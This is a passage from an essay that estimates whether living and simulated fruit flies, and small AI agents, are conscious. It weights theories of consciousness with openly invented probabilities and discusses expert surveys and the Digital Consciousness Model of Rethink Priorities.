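A simpler calculation uses the four families directly. All the probabilities in the next table are invented. The balanced weights are 0.3 for workspace theory, 0.2 for higher-order theories, 0.2 for integrated information theory and 0.3 for biological views. The physical weights suit someone who strongly suspects that the hardware matters. They are 0.1 each for workspace theory and higher-order theories, and 0.4 each for integrated information theory and biological views.

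| System | Workspace | Higher-order | Integrated information | Biological | Total, balanced weights | Total, physical weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living fly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.745 |
| Point-neuron fly, ordinary computer | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| Molecular fly, ordinary computer | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.109 |
| Crude agent with a workspace and a monitor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.108 |
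| Point-neuron fly, one circuit per neuron | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.176 | 0.233 |

For the point-neuron fly on an ordinary computer, the balanced total is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.078. The table generously assumes that both simulations keep any workspace or monitor that the living fly has. The crude agent gets 0.5 rather than 1 from workspace and higher-order theories because these theories may need further conditions to exclude tiny programs.

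Moving from balanced to physical weights makes the living fly a stronger candidate for consciousness and its point-neuron simulation on an ordinary computer a weaker one. Integrated information theory and biological views supply 87% of the living fly's balanced total, while workspace and higher-order theories supply 90% of the simulation's. Evidence for integrated information theory and biological views would therefore widen the gap between the animal and the simulation, even if nobody learned anything new about either.

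Molecular detail raises the total from 0.078 to 0.132 only because of the 0.2 entered under biological views, which allows for the modest version of Seth's view. Someone who accepted the strong version would lower that number to about 0.02, and the extra detail would add nothing. Changing the hardware raises the total more. A point-neuron fly with a physical circuit for each neuron scores higher than the molecular fly with either set of weights, and it is the only simulation whose total is higher with the physical weights.

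The crude agent looks about twice as good a candidate for consciousness as the molecular fly with balanced weights, and almost equally good with physical weights. If workspace and higher-order theories keep their 3:2 ratio, the crude agent becomes a better candidate than even the living fly once these theories together have more than about 71% of the weight. Someone who strongly believes in computational theories should therefore worry more about small programs with the right design than about insects.

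The weights also limit how far new facts about flies can raise the estimate. If biologists proved that flies have a workspace and a reality monitor, and that the point-neuron model preserves both, the model's total would rise to about 0.51 with balanced weights but only to 0.21 with physical weights. The rest is belief that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues recommend dividing belief among the objections in this way, and they say that the number of objections is not itself an argument. Digital consciousness still deserves attention if someone has any belief left over, no matter how many objections she has considered.

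### What researchers find promising

Researchers' preferences are fairly close to the balanced weights. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* reports the opinions of roughly 250 people in two groups, labelled NYU and ASSC (the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness). Asked which theories they found most promising, with several answers allowed, 39% chose global workspace theory, 33% biological theories, 26% integrated information theory and 22% higher-order theories. Workspace theory also came first in an older survey of 249 people, about 40% of them experts on consciousness (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018, *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*).

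Respondents chose about three theories each on average, and finding a theory promising isn't the same as believing it. If we still weight the four families in proportion to the choices they received, workspace theory gets 0.33, biological views 0.28, integrated information theory 0.21 and higher-order theories 0.18. But 61% of all choices went to options outside these families, including predictive processing (26%), panpsychism (15%) and the illusionist view (14%).

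Shiller, Duffy and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, present a broader calculation in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). Their model includes 13 "stances", which range from theories such as global workspace theory to informal views, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Under every stance, each system starts with a 1/6 probability of being conscious. Experts then estimate whether the system has each of 206 indicators, and the model raises or lowers the probability according to how much each indicator matters under that stance. Finally, the model averages the probabilities across the stances.

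With equal weights, the median results were 0.85 for humans, 0.47 for chickens, 0.08 for the language models of 2024 and 0.006 for ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. Humans score below 1 because the model leaves out what each of us knows from introspection. Chickens are the closest of these to a fly, and their results range from 0.2 on the higher-order stance to 0.82 on a stance that emphasises controlling a body. Shiller and colleagues leave insects, nematodes and brain emulations for later work.

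They also asked 13 consciousness experts to rate the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. Weighting the stances by the average ratings moved the result for chickens from 0.47 to 0.49 and left the other three results unchanged. The experts disagreed widely, however, which makes this stability less reassuring. The stance based on similarity to living things averaged 5.5, but two experts gave it 0 and three gave it 9. Integrated information theory averaged 1.9, but four experts gave it 0 and one gave it 8.

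The disagreement becomes clear if we apply individual experts' ratings to the invented probabilities for flies, using the stance about living things to represent the biological views.

| Source of the weights | Workspace | Higher-order | Integrated information | Biological | Living fly | Point-neuron fly | Crude agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey choices | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
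| Average of the 13 experts | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| One expert | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Another expert | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The expert in the third row considers a living fly and its simulation equally unlikely to be conscious, and a small program far more likely than either. The expert in the last row considers the living fly about 16 times as likely to be conscious as the simulation. The average of 0.43 for the living fly doesn't reflect either expert's view.

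### Problems with averaging

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse their own final probabilities, mainly because these depend on the starting probability. Their evidence about chickens multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 4.6. A starting probability of 1/6 means odds of 0.2 to 1, which become 0.92 to 1, or a probability of 0.48. The same evidence raises a starting probability of 0.01 to about 0.04, and one of 0.9 to 0.98. The team trusts the direction of each change and the ranking of the systems more than the numbers. In the discussion of *digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, a forum post about the model, a reply on the team's behalf says nobody should put the results straight into a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

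The results also depend on how the team turned words such as "strong support" into numbers. When they reduced nine grades of evidence to five, the result for humans on the workspace stance fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 and the result for chickens fell from 0.57 to 0.3, but the ranking stayed the same. The model also treats related indicators as separate evidence, so it may count the same ability more than once.

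A weighted average covers only the theories on the list. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an unknown theory but decided against it, because nobody can say how likely it is or what it would imply. But if someone reserves 20% of her belief for theories that nobody has thought of yet, the point-neuron fly's balanced total could be from 0.06 to 0.26, depending on what those theories imply. This range is wider than the gap between the point-neuron fly's total and the molecular fly's.

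The formula of Chandaria and colleagues also assumes that evidence about a particular system has no bearing on which theory is true. They defend this as a modelling choice because people choose theories mainly by philosophical argument. But clear cases do affect which theories we believe, and they themselves count the locked-in patient as a reason not to put much weight on behaviour. Suppose we became certain that living flies are conscious. On the invented numbers, this was much more probable under integrated information theory and biological views than under the other two families, so their combined weight would rise from 0.5 to about 0.87. The point-neuron fly's total would rise too, because a workspace or higher-order theorist would now infer that flies have the organisation that the model copies. But it would reach only 0.078 / 0.52 = 0.15, since most of the weight would now be on theories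 under which the copy feels nothing.

Averaging also assumes that the question has a yes-or-no answer. Shiller and colleagues treat consciousness as present or absent, and suggest that people who think it comes in degrees could read the result as an expected amount. That reading doesn't help if Carruthers is right that there is no fact about whether a fly's brain is similar enough to a human workspace. On his view, the 0.2 in the workspace column is not the probability of anything research could discover.

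Finally, a single total is misleading when a computer runs many copies of the same animal. The copies have the same organisation and run on the same kind of hardware, so if one is conscious, nearly all of them are. On the balanced weights, the total for a point-neuron fly is 0.078. For a data centre running a billion of these flies, that means roughly a 92% chance that none is conscious and an 8% chance that nearly all are. The expected number of conscious flies is 78 million, but none of the theories predicts that number.
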